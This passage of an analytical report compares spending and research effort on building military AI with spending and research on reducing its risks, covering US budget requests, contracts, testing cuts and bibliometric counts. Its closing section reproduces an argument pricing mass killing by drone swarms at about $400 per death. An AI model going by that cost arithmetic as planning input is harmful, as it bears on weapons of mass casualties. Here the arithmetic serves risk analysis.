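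None of these totals shows whether good projects lack funding, and the two pieces of evidence on that question conflict. The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round and funded 12. Longview puts the "promising proposals" at more than $68 million, compared with $5.4 million in awards. This suggests that the field has far more ideas than money, but "promising" is the judgment of a fund that is looking for donors, and the proposals were for nuclear risk as a whole. Founders Pledge's fund took in $8.25 million in 2025, gave away $1.67 million, and held $7.46 million in early December. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and the fund planned to spend most of it in the following quarters. At the end of 2025, that fund, at least, was limited by the time it takes to find and check projects.

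## Government spending on building and testing military AI

Governments spend far more on military AI than donors spend on addressing its risks. Some governments publish detailed budgets. The United States is the most open of the large military powers, but its best-known spending figure is easy to misread.

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack). DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* gives both figures and also reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office the Pentagon set up in 2025 to get cheap drones to troops quickly, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The new request would give the group up to $54.6 billion,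 more than 240 times as much.

The $53.6 billion and $54.6 billion figures cover largely the same money, so adding them would count nearly all of it twice. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* splits the group's request into $1 billion in the regular budget and $53.6 billion in a separate bill.

The 24,000 per cent increase compares one small office's budget with a request for the whole department. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, operations, training and maintenance. In 2026 the armed services paid for most of that from their own budgets. The fourfold rise from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion is a fairer comparison, although the second figure also includes logistics. The group would have up to five years to spend its $54.6 billion. Spread evenly over five years,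 that is $10.9 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026. If the group used its option to spend everything in two years, it would spend $27.3 billion a year.

Much of the request would buy hardware. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, shows $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". Of that, $39.2 billion is for Drone Dominance, a programme that buys drones and expands the factories that make them. A remotely controlled drone may contain no AI, and software is only part of the price of an autonomous one.

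Most of the money for AI itself is in another category, a $58.5 billion one that also covers the networks linking commanders to weapons. It includes $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure, and $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and office systems. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, shares $2.3 billion with a related network. Only $2.2 billion is for research on new AI techniques. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. If the two research categories are comparable, research funding has grown much more slowly than one would expect from the headlines.

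### What Congress had approved by December 2026

Nearly all of the $54.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Congress first used it for defence in 2025. In June 2026 it passed another reconciliation bill, with $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security but nothing for defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Republicans then planned a third bill with $60 billion for defence, although the administration wanted $350 billion. Most of the $60 billion would probably go to needs arising from the war with Iran, especially replacing munitions, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The bill was still in doubt in late October, when Myers's *Funding, force-structure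 issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) reported that the start-up money for a new autonomous warfare command depended on it.

Two months into the 2027 fiscal year, Congress had not passed a regular defence budget either, so the large increase was still only a request. Congress had passed a stopgap law that ran until 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. A stopgap holds spending at the previous year's level, excluding anything that Congress funded through reconciliation that year. Unless Congress writes in an exception, the Pentagon may not start new programmes or speed up production under a stopgap.

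The committee bills give a better idea of what the group may eventually get. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion for the group, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. If the Senate's money comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group will probably get between $1 billion and $4 billion. That is 2 to 7 per cent of what the administration sought, but 4 to 18 times what the group had in 2026.

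The senators who cut the sum objected to how the drone programme was to be funded and were not trying to slow it. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, their committee argues that such programmes need steady yearly funding instead of "one-time infusions of cash", and complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money after almost a year. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drones if reconciliation fails.

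### Contracts and hidden spending

Contracts are a check on budget requests because they record what agencies have agreed to buy. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected every new federal contract from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. They found 1,743, to which agencies had committed $7.2 billion, or about $2.9 billion a year. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, though agencies may never order most of that. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of this potential value.

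The committed sum was more than ten times the $675 million in their previous batch, which covered January 2022 to September 2023. Some of that growth may reflect wider use of the term "AI", because a keyword search misses AI contracts that don't use the term and picks up more of them as it becomes fashionable. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market research service GovWin IQ, used a different method and found $5.6 billion in commitments over three fiscal years, with growth of only 6 per cent. Its yearly rate is between four and five times that of the $675 million batch, which covers roughly the same period.

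Neither method counts all military AI spending, because the Pentagon does not itemise its classified programmes in public and often buys AI as part of something else. The $53.6 billion for autonomy leaves out one of the Air Force's most prominent autonomous aircraft, the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It is in a separate $21 billion category with munitions and counter-drone technology. About 70 per cent of the reconciliation request would go to accounts run by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and CSIS notes that public documents contain little about what those accounts would pay for.

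### China and Britain

China publishes a single figure for total defence spending and none for military AI, so outsiders have to estimate AI spending from partial records. The most careful public attempt is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They picked out 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020. Extrapolating from these contracts, they concluded that the military as a whole was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment.

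That was close to what the Pentagon requested for AI research a few years later, although the Chinese figure covers equipment rather than research. It leaves out secret purchases, so it is best treated as a minimum for 2020. It also predates the war in Ukraine and the spread of large language models. The true figure for 2026 could be several times higher, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say by how much.

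Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament, plus over £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons. Together these come to somewhat more than £1 billion a year. The figures are for planned, not actual, spending, and like the American figures they combine software with airframes. The evidence doesn't show whether Britain and China each spend a tenth of what the United States does or a third.

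### Money for testing and safety

No government publishes a total for how much it spends on making military AI safer. Greenberg Traurig's breakdown of the American budget request has no line for testing AI or making it safe, though individual programmes pay for some of both.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. The armed services carry out most of the tests, and the office approves their plans and judges the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He called some of its functions redundant and said they slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries for the 48 positions cut come to only a small fraction of that,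 so most of the saving must have come from contractors and their work.

The office covers weapons from rifles to aircraft carriers, so only a small part of the $300 million can have been for AI. But AI probably needs this kind of scrutiny more than most weapons. A shell behaves much the same on a test range as in battle, while software trained on one set of images to recognise vehicles may fail when the enemy paints its vehicles differently. Someone without a stake in the programme needs to look for such failures.

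DARPA's GARD programme, which began in 2019, developed defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. A later programme, ASIMOV, looks for ways to measure how ethically difficult a task would be for an autonomous weapon and whether the weapon is ready for it. A DARPA programme usually costs tens of millions of dollars over several years, which is much more than any private donor's grant for military AI but far less than the Drone Dominance programme.

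The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and later gave staff in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the job of applying them. The headline request doesn't show the cost of this work either. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* summarises congressional auditors' interviews with purchasing officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department. The officials said a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it hard to understand an AI system's risks or to set measures of its performance.

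The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has the same shortage of people. According to the Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, it lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to spend its new budget in a year. The commentary also describes growing anxiety in Congress about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" and may not suit a force with thousands of these weapons in the air at once.

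### Pentagon money in universities

Many of the academics who could study these failures depend on the Pentagon for funding. Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the leading computer science schools in the United States, gets 42 per cent of its research money from the Defense Department. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) give this figure in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, which examines what the Pentagon asks of academics in return. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website and kept those from the Defense Department, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search and sort the documents, then read a selection closely.

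Their first finding is that the line between basic and applied research is thin. One fellowship invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" with no product in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. A call for basic research on laser sensing mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. The fellowship's neuroscience topic once included brain-machine interfaces, which link the brain to a computer, to help people recover from head injuries. In later years, the interfaces were for connecting soldiers to AI. Researchers who want the money learn to describe their work in terms of military needs, but because it is called "basic", they can think of it as unconnected to weapons.

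Widder and colleagues also found that the calls often praise a technique and then mention a difficulty that more research should solve, a pattern they name "one small problem". Until about 2020 the Pentagon had much more serious doubts about deep learning, the method behind most current AI. A 2018 call cited its "crippling fragility", and several calls ruled it out altogether. Later calls still acknowledged that tiny changes in operating conditions could make it fail, but treated its military use as inevitable. The Pentagon had come to treat evidence that a method is unreliable as a reason to fund more work on it. Like weapons testing, such work can count as both capability spending and risk reduction.

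The study is limited evidence of funders' influence on researchers. A call for proposals shows what officials hoped to fund, not what they did fund or what researchers then discovered. Researchers also influence funders, since academic methods appeared in the calls soon after they became popular in universities. Widder and colleagues, who are openly critical of American militarism, describe their examples as indicative. They did not try to measure how common each pattern is, and did not calculate what share of the money went to reducing risk. Still, their work makes it doubtful that university AI research can be an independent counterweight to capability spending, when so much of that research has the same funder.

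### Reliable for whom?

Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that it needs no separate safety budget because armed forces already have strong reasons to make their systems reliable. A drone that attacks its own side or crashes when jammed loses battles. The fate of Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier attempt to field thousands of cheap drones, supports them to some extent, because the buyers noticed that the products didn't work. According to the same commentary in Defense One, the drones had persistent technical faults, many of the candidate systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and Congress lost patience with the programme's lack of transparency about costs. On this view, engineers do most of the safety work inside ordinary weapons programmes, where outsiders can't see it in the accounts.

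The argument is strongest for failures that hurt the weapon's owner and weaker for harm to other people. It can fail completely for relations between two nuclear powers, because a system can be dangerous when it works as intended, and better testing can then make the danger worse. Suppose one country builds software that finds its rival's mobile missile launchers almost without error, and the software passes every test. The rival can no longer be sure that its missiles would survive a first strike. In a crisis, it may disperse them early, give local commanders the authority to launch, or fire the missiles before it loses them.

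Two militaries' air-defence networks could also react to each other in dangerous ways. Each side can test its own network thoroughly, but neither can test how the two interact, because neither will share its software. Reducing that risk takes notifications, agreed limits or at least talks between the two militaries. A drone programme manager has no budget for any of these and gets no credit for them.

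Reliability does help prevent one strategic danger, the false alarm. A warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile threatens both sides, so its owner has a strong reason to fix it. Some ordinary testing should therefore count as spending on reducing strategic risk, but it is a poor substitute for funding work aimed directly at stability.

### The ratio of building to risk reduction

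The table divides three measures of American spending on building military AI by three estimates of yearly spending on risk reduction. The first two estimates are the low and high totals for grants and related funding, $0.95 million and $14.94 million a year. The third adds a generous $500 million for government work. That figure includes the $300 million that the Pentagon expected to save at its test office, as if all of it had gone to AI, and a guess of $200 million for DARPA's research, responsible-AI staff and testing elsewhere.

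| Spending on building | Dollars per dollar of risk reduction, low total | High total | High total plus $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts labelled AI, $2.9 billion a year | 3,100 | 190 | 6 |
| Request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026, $13.4 billion | 14,000 | 900 | 26 |
| Request for AI and autonomy, fiscal 2027, $112.5 billion | 120,000 | 7,500 | 220 |

The ratios range from 6 to 120,000, so a writer could choose almost any ratio to suit an argument. The largest are the least meaningful because they count a multi-year request, which Congress has mostly not granted, as one year's spending. The 2026 request is a reasonable middle case, though it is also only a request. For accidents and malfunctions, the right comparison includes government testing, which gives a ratio of 26, or probably higher because the $500 million figure is generous. Most of that testing is irrelevant to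 strategic risk, for which a ratio between 900 and 14,000 is more realistic. Even these ratios compare American spending on weapons with grants from several countries, and they omit whatever diplomats and defence ministries do in private.

A high ratio alone can't show that risk reduction gets too little money. If Congress gave the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion instead of $54.6 billion, the ratio for that office would fall by 98 per cent without any more talks with China or drone tests. The ratio would also fall if the Pentagon spent $500 million on useless safety studies.

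Independent testing should grow roughly in line with the number of new systems, because each one can fail in its own way. Instead, the Pentagon halved the staff of its test office in 2025, and a year later it asked for four times as much money for autonomous systems. No public figures show that the military services' own testers have made up the difference. Unless they have, each new system will get less outside scrutiny than earlier ones did.

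## Counts of papers and researchers

Ruhl called the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied as well as under-funded. Research should be easier to measure than money, because published papers are publicly recorded. Bibliometric studies measure a literature using the titles, keywords and reference lists in publication databases. Such studies exist for global catastrophic risk, AI safety, military machine learning and the law of autonomous weapons. None seems to exist on how military AI might start or worsen a great-power war, which is the most important question here.

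The neighbouring counts still give some idea of how much other fields publish and how often strategic questions come up in them, but counts for similar-sounding subjects can differ enormously. Bernardelli and Giudici (2025), in *AI Risk Management*, searched the Scopus database for papers with "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" in the title or keywords and found 129. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, has figures that imply about 56,000 articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024. Most of the difference between these two counts comes from the methods used.

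### How to count a literature

Anyone counting papers first has to choose a database. Web of Science and Scopus are commercial products that mainly cover journals and conference papers. OpenAlex is free and broader, but it tends to miss anything without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to articles. The people doing the count then choose search terms and screen the results by reading titles and abstracts to remove false hits.

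Keyword searches can return many false hits. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre, 2022) searched Web of Science for papers that mention both "machine learning" and "military". One of the main themes it found was post-traumatic stress in veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. Those papers belong in that study, but someone counting research on the dangers of military AI would have to remove them.

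Searches also miss relevant papers. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that its search missed a paper Jehn had co-written on growing seaweed to feed people after a nuclear war, because that paper never used the term "global catastrophic risk".

A good count corrects for both errors:

estimated papers = hits × share of a sample of hits that is relevant ÷ share of a known reading list that the search finds

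Suppose, with numbers invented for this example, that a search for AI together with "escalation", "deterrence" or "nuclear command" returns 2,000 papers. A researcher reads 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 50, or 25 per cent, are about strategic risk from military AI. That suggests about 500 of the 2,000 are relevant. She then takes 80 relevant works from university reading lists and finds that the search returned 48 of them, or 60 per cent. If it finds the rest of the literature at the same rate, the total is 500 ÷ 0.60, or about 830. Both samples are small, so chance alone could put the true figure between about 600 and 1,100.

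The reading list can also make the estimate too low. Teachers tend to assign well-known papers, which a search finds more easily than obscure ones because they use standard terms and appear in major journals. The estimate may also cover more than the database contains. If 25 of the 32 missing works are think-tank reports that the database doesn't index, the search found 48 of the 55 indexed papers, or 87 per cent. The database would then contain about 570 relevant papers, and the remaining 260 in the estimate would be mostly reports.

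None of the studies in this section corrects its total for missed papers, though Jehn and colleagues list subjects that their search would have missed. Each total is therefore best read as a count of what one search found.

### Catastrophic risk and AI safety

On 3 July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex for documents mentioning "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They used software to group documents with overlapping reference lists, on the assumption that papers citing the same works belong to the same field. About half shared too few references with the others to fit into any group. The team also dropped groups that used "existential risk" in another sense, such as the threat an illness poses to one patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten groups.

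AI has its own cluster and usually accounts for about a quarter of the publications each year. Nuclear war has no cluster, and the team found only a few papers on it. They found no document that explicitly treats great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk. One of the AI papers they describe, a chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, is about military applications. The governance cluster includes a paper proposing a universal peace treaty, partly to stop states from using a superintelligent AI in war. The review describes only typical papers, so there may be a few more on military AI, but a large group would probably have had its own heading, as the ethics of digital minds did.

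A quarter of 1,105 is about 275, so the field produced a few hundred papers on AI and perhaps a handful on its military uses. This is good support for the 2022 claim by Maas and his co-authors that researchers on global catastrophic risk had paid little attention to military AI. The two sources are not fully independent, since three of the count's nine authors work at the Cambridge centre that produced the Maas chapter. But anyone can repeat the search behind the count, so it is better evidence than another expert's impression.

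The catastrophic-risk search is a much weaker guide to work by scholars outside that field. A search of Web of Science found 5,038 articles about nuclear weapons published between 1946 and 2021, more than the total number of documents in the catastrophic-risk search. Jehn and colleagues explain that nuclear scholars were working decades before anyone coined the term "global catastrophic risk". They also cite a study of the UN's digital library, in which 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards were about nuclear war. A specialist in nuclear crises who writes about AI in early warning has little reason to use the newer vocabulary, so the search would probably miss the paper.

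Authors most often compare military AI with AI safety, where counts of papers vary with the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory does not state a worldwide total for AI safety, but it attributes 11,829 articles to authors in the United States and puts their share at 21 per cent, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It breaks the articles down by country and organisation but does not say how many concern military systems. Carnegie Mellon, which relies heavily on Defense Department money, has more articles than any other organisation, with 646. The department may therefore have funded some of this research, perhaps to make its own systems more reliable.

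A narrower count from 2026 used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes that year's NeurIPS.

The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects, none of which is military use. The largest is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers. The 298 papers on adversarial robustness might include one on how camouflage fools target recognition, and the 26 on policy and governance might include one on arms control. The lack of a military category is weak evidence of neglect, because these conferences publish little safety research on any particular catastrophe. Biological risk has its own category,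 but it contains three papers. The full list is public, and searching it for military terms would be a better test than looking at the category names.

### Military technology, law and ethics

Galán and colleagues found 525 relevant documents on military AI published up to 2021. Electrical engineering was the largest subject area, with 161 documents, followed by AI research with 119. The team's list of the main areas includes optics, telecommunications, psychiatry and surgery, but not law, ethics or international relations. They sorted recent themes into five groups: psychological disorders, data about soldiers, machine-learning techniques, robotics and smart devices, and military medicine.

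*Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a Turkish study, found that nearly all papers on armed drones are technical and that there is very little joint work with the social sciences. Chinese researchers lead the field, followed by Americans.

Pandey, Chakraborty and Khandal (2024), in *Scientometric Study of Research on AI & ML Application in Defence Technology*, found more work on strategy than Galán and colleagues did. Their longer list of search terms, which included "warfare", "battlefield" and "autonomous weapon", returned 417 documents from 1991 to January 2023. The journals with the most papers include IEEE Access, an engineering journal, and the Journal of Strategic Studies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and several law journals also appear. The search terms probably explain the difference between the two studies. A search for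 "machine learning" favours papers by people who build such systems, while lawyers and strategists also use the term "autonomous weapon".

Yulian, Kustiawan and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in law, in *Reconstructing International Humanitarian Law for the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They searched Scopus for documents on autonomous weapons and international law from 2014 to 2025 and found 621. They describe several rounds of screening to remove duplicates and purely technical papers, but report that all 621 documents passed. A keyword search is very unlikely to return only relevant papers, so the figure is better treated as a raw number of hits.

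*The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts* (2024) is a more selective review and covers far fewer articles. Meslin, Ten Thij and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and HeinOnline, a legal database. They found 162 relevant articles and could get the full text of 114. The legal articles mostly discuss the laws of war, including whether a machine can tell civilians from soldiers and who is responsible when it kills unlawfully. Of the 44 articles published from 2022 to February 2024, only eight mention the war in Ukraine, where armies were testing autonomous weapons.

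Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, show how much screening can change a count of papers. They searched five databases for work from 2013 to 2023 on trust in autonomous weapons, with terms such as "trustworthy", "safety" and "responsibility". The search returned 10,354 results. Removing duplicates and papers on civilian subjects left 629, so the raw count would have overstated the military literature about sixteenfold. A closer reading left 45.

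They also list the aim of each paper they kept, so strategic and humanitarian subjects can be compared. The list has 46 entries, one more than the count in the text. Two are about nuclear stability or deterrence, and a third is about autonomous weapons from a security studies viewpoint. About 20 are about ethics, law, responsibility or human control, and most of the rest are about engineering or how soldiers work with machines.

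If that sample were representative, strategic papers would be about 4 per cent of the 629, or 27 papers in 11 years. The sample is almost certainly unrepresentative, because a search for "trustworthy" and "responsibility" will pick up papers on ethics more readily than papers on deterrence. Sorting papers by their main aim also leaves some strategic work uncounted. Cools and Maathuis themselves discuss first-strike instability, the danger that fast, precise weapons tempt a state to attack before its rival does, in a paper that is mainly about trust.

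International relations is the field most likely to contain strategic research, but its two main reviews give no counts. Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, call the field's work on AI "thriving yet still fragmented". Bode (2025), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, finds that this work goes back further than expected and has four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. The first theme shows that the field does study strategic questions, but the share of its work devoted to them is unknown.

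The table compares the counts as rough yearly rates. The rates for the conferences and for catastrophic risk come from a single recent year because those counts grew quickly.

| Count | Subject and period | Documents | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | AI safety, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 9,300 |
| Three machine-learning conferences | AI safety, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 744 in 2025 |
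| Jehn and colleagues | Catastrophic and existential risk, to mid-2024 | 1,105 | About 150 in 2023 |
| Cools and Maathuis | Military papers from a search on trust in autonomous weapons, 2013–2023 | 629 | 57 |
| Yulian and colleagues | Autonomous weapons and international law, 2014–2025 | 621 | 52 |
| Pandey and colleagues | AI in defence technology, 1991–January 2023 | 417 | 13 |
| Meslin and colleagues | Ethics and law of AI in armed conflict, 2012–February 2024 | 162 | 13 |

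Researchers publish between 14 and 180 times as many papers a year on AI safety as on the law of autonomous weapons, depending on which count of safety papers is used. The gap would remain even if either count were quite inaccurate. The table has no row for strategic risk because no published count seems to separate it from humanitarian risk. The claim that humanitarian subjects crowd out strategic ones therefore rests on expert testimony and small samples, such as the one from Cools and Maathuis.

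Two people might fill this gap in a month. One could draw 300 papers at random from the law, defence and international relations searches and code each as strategic, humanitarian, both or neither. The other could code the same papers to show how often people disagree.

### Reports outside the journals

These counts omit most of the best evidence against the claim of neglect. Think tanks and UN bodies publish much of the research on strategic risk as reports on their own websites, and journal databases leave out most of those reports.

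Footnotes are a better guide to this work. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, cites a RAND paper from April 2018, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, and a SIPRI volume from May 2019 on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk in Europe and North America. It also cites James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (Oxford University Press, 2023). SIPRI later published a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), and a background paper on nuclear weapons and AI in September 2024. In June 2025 SIPRI (2025) wrote about AI and nuclear risk again, citing a new brief on AI in military decision-making from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). SIPRI published *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) that October.

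That makes eight substantial works in seven and a half years, drawn from the footnotes of two papers and SIPRI's own publications. A full list would be much longer and would include the CNAS work on confidence-building measures and the Federation of American Scientists' papers on AI in nuclear command. Strategic risk has clearly been studied, but five of the eight works come from SIPRI. That is partly because SIPRI tends to cite its own work, but a field in which one institute produces so much of the research is probably small.

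The UN Institute for Disarmament Research lists at least 20 of its own publications on military AI from 2017 to 2023. Two are about confidence-building measures for AI, and perhaps three more deal with arms control or international stability in some way. Most of the others are about autonomous weapons, human control, or the data that military systems depend on.

UN diplomacy shaped that choice of subjects. A 2021 UNIDIR paper counts 15 in-depth studies since 2013 and explains that they largely addressed topics that the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons had found relevant. That group works under a treaty on conventional weapons and mainly discusses the laws of war. A later UNIDIR report notes that UN discussion of military AI had so far been mainly in this group, although armed forces use AI for many tasks besides weapons. This supports Ruhl's view that the largest organisations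 concentrated on humanitarian issues, at least up to 2023.

Reports are harder to count than papers. An infographic or a conference summary counts as much as a research report in the UNIDIR list. Think tanks also tend to publish the same work several times, as a report, a summary and a magazine article, and nobody screens for duplicates. Counting pages or research time would be fairer, but only the institutes have the information to do this.

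Adding reports would also raise the count on the other side of the comparison. Jehn and colleagues note that much technical work on advanced AI appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and they cite a 2022 study finding that only a small fraction of such research had reached academic journals and conferences. If databases miss most of the work in both fields, correcting for the omissions may change the ratio between them less than expected.

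Paper counts also miss strategic work because of language. Several of these studies accepted only papers in English, but experts in three of the five recognised nuclear powers, China, France and Russia, write partly or mostly in other languages. The European Leadership Network commissioned bibliographies on AI in nuclear decision-making from experts on China, France, Russia and Britain. Much of the Russian bibliography, including its sections on early warning and the command of nuclear forces, comes from Russian military journals. The British one relies partly on government documents and the work of non-governmental organisations. An English-language search of Scopus would find few of these sources. The four bibliographies would be a good test of how much a search misses, because specialists chose the works by subject, not by where they were published.

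### Headcounts

Counting researchers would avoid some of the problems of counting papers, since each researcher counts once however many reports she writes. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and the rest on non-technical work such as governance. He listed organisations and estimated the staff of each.

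There seems to be no similar estimate for military AI, partly because the field has few specialised organisations. Most people who write about military AI are nuclear analysts, lawyers or engineers who do so for part of the year. Counting authors as a workforce would be badly misleading. The 417 documents in the study by Pandey and colleagues have 1,243 different authors, with an average of about 3.5 per document, so the average author wrote only 1.2 of them over 32 years. As far as this database shows, nearly all of these people worked on the subject only briefly.

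Converting papers into full-time posts requires a guess at how long each paper takes. If each of the 621 documents on autonomous weapons and international law took two authors three months, the whole literature would represent about 310 years of work, or 26 full-time researchers over the 12 years. The same rule would give about 4,700 full-time researchers for the AI safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures, more than four times McAleese's estimate. Either the observatory defines AI safety much more broadly than he does, or most of the authors are academics who don't work for the organisations on his list. In both cases, dividing his 1,100 by 26 would be misleading, because the two figures count different things.

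The best available way to count researchers working on strategic risk is to guess how many each institute employs. About ten institutes regularly publish on the subject in English. If each has the equivalent of three to ten people working on it full time, the total is between 30 and 100. This overlaps with the five to 75 researchers that known and suspected grants could pay for, although governments provide part of the support. AI safety would then have between 11 and 37 times as many people, a smaller gap than the one in funding. That is plausible, because AI safety organisations spend heavily on computing and compete with technology companies for staff. But the estimate depends on guessed staff numbers, and calling each institute to ask would be better.

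If the true number of researchers is near the lower end, about 30, even a small training programme could noticeably enlarge the field. The one that Carnegie funded in 2025 takes 25 to 30 nuclear specialists a year. If half of them went on to spend a third of their time on AI, each year's class would add the equivalent of four or five full-time researchers. An equivalent programme in AI safety would hardly change the total number of AI safety researchers.

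### Classified research

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also study military AI, and they keep many of the results secret. Galán and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to military databases. Pandey and colleagues, whose lead author works at an Indian defence laboratory, suggest that secrecy is one reason researchers in this field seldom work with foreigners. Only 14.6 per cent of the documents they collected have authors from more than one country, compared with 27.1 per cent of the papers on AI risk that Bernardelli and Giudici collected. The two samples differ in many ways, but the lower share for military AI is consistent with some of the work being secret.

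A public reading list contains no secret papers, so neither statistical corrections nor additional databases can recover classified research. Declassification may reveal what existed, usually decades later.

Secrecy probably hides some subjects more than others. Lawyers who write about how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons want other lawyers to read their work, so most of it is public. Research on how to build the weapons is often secret. Research on strategic risk is partly secret. A think tank can write openly about false alarms in general, but only people with clearances can study how a particular warning system fails or run a war game with real plans. The public literature may therefore exaggerate the gap between humanitarian and strategic research, though nobody outside governments knows by how much.

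Russian publications give outsiders a partial view of this research. The European Leadership Network bibliography describes two separate groups of experts. One writes in military journals about early warning and command, and the other writes in international relations journals about strategic stability and arms control. If the same division exists in other countries, and the first group's work there is mostly secret, scholars who write about stability may know little about the systems and officers who know the systems may rarely write about stability, a problem that more papers from either group would not solve.

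Counts of AI safety research are also too low, because AI companies don't publish all of their internal safety work. The omission is probably less serious than in military AI, since companies gain prestige and recruits from publishing, while an officer may go to prison for publishing classified work.

How much the hidden research matters depends on its purpose. A secret study that finds a fault in a missile-warning system can make the public safer by leading to a repair, even if the public never hears about it. Public counts are a poor guide to that kind of work. But agreements between rivals, such as hotlines, notifications and codes of conduct, need ideas that both sides can read and discuss. A classified American study of how Chinese air defences might react to a swarm of drones can't help Chinese officials plan for the same encounter, because they will never see it. Nearly all the usable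 ideas for these agreements therefore come from the open literature and the few dozen people who produce it.

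## Arguments about how military AI could cause a global catastrophe

Whether 30 to 100 researchers are enough to study the strategic risks of military AI depends on how large those risks are. Military AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the danger from past cases. Researchers instead trace possible chains of cause and effect, in which an AI system does something, people or other machines react, and after several more steps over a million people die. A scenario with even one implausible step is unlikely.

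### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The simplest story involves huge numbers of small drones. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army or similar organisation. Rifles and tanks fail this test, because more deaths require more soldiers. A "slaughterbot", a tiny drone that finds a person and fires a bullet or sets off a charge, would pass it. Aguirre thinks mass production could bring the price down to $100. He assumes that half the drones kill someone and that delivery doubles the cost:

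cost per death = price of a drone × 2 for delivery ÷ share of drones that kill = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

At that price, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. A million deaths, the threshold for a global catastrophe, would take two million drones and $400 million. Aguirre adds that leaders would be more tempted to use such drones than nuclear weapons. The drones would leave land and buildings intact and could pick out victims by face, uniform or ethnic group.

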